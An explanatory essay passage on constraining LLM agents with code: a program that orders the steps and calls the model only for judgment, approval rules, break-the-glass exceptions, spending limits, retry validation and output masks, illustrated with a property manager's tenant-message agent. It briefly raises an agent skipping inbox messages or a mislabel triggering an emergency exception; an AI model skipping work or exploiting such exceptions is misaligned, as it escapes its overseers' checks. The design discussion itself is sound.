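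*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has an ordinary program, rather than the model, control the order of the steps. The program calls the model only for steps that need judgment. The manager's program could loop through the inbox and ask the model about one message at a time, so the model would have no opportunity to skip one.

On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, Qi and colleagues' agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scores 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may differ in other ways, so the program's control over the steps may not explain the whole gain. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended work, such as research with no known sequence of stages, may go better when the model controls the steps.

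### What checks can't do

Code can enforce only what someone has defined. Of the 38 weaknesses that Weng and colleagues fixed, 15 remained partly open, in some cases because a complete fix would have required judging meaning. The manager can write code that blocks unapproved bookings, but not code that recognizes every cold or dismissive reply.

A check can also do harm when it works as designed. If a pipe bursts while the manager is asleep, the approval rule prevents the agent from calling a plumber. Baracaldo gives a similar example, in which one rule forbids an agent to send email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact. Hospitals deal with this through "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission.

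The manager could likewise allow one emergency booking without approval. But if the exception applies whenever the model labels a message URGENT, the rule again depends on the model's judgment. A spending limit and an automatic call to the manager's phone, both enforced by code, would reduce the damage from a wrong label.

A good prompt still matters when software checks the outputs, because repeated rejections cause delays and can leave a message without an answer. Suppose the software validates each answer and allows three attempts. If 30% of answers are invalid and the attempts are independent, all three fail for about 27 messages in 1,000. If a better prompt reduces the invalid share to 2%, all three fail for about eight messages in a million. Failures on the same message tend to repeat, so the real figures would probably be higher.

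A mask ensures that every answer is a valid label, but the prompt still affects whether it is the right one. If the manager deleted the task description and kept the mask, every tenant's message would still be labeled URGENT or ROUTINE, but the model would have to guess from those two words what the manager wanted to know.
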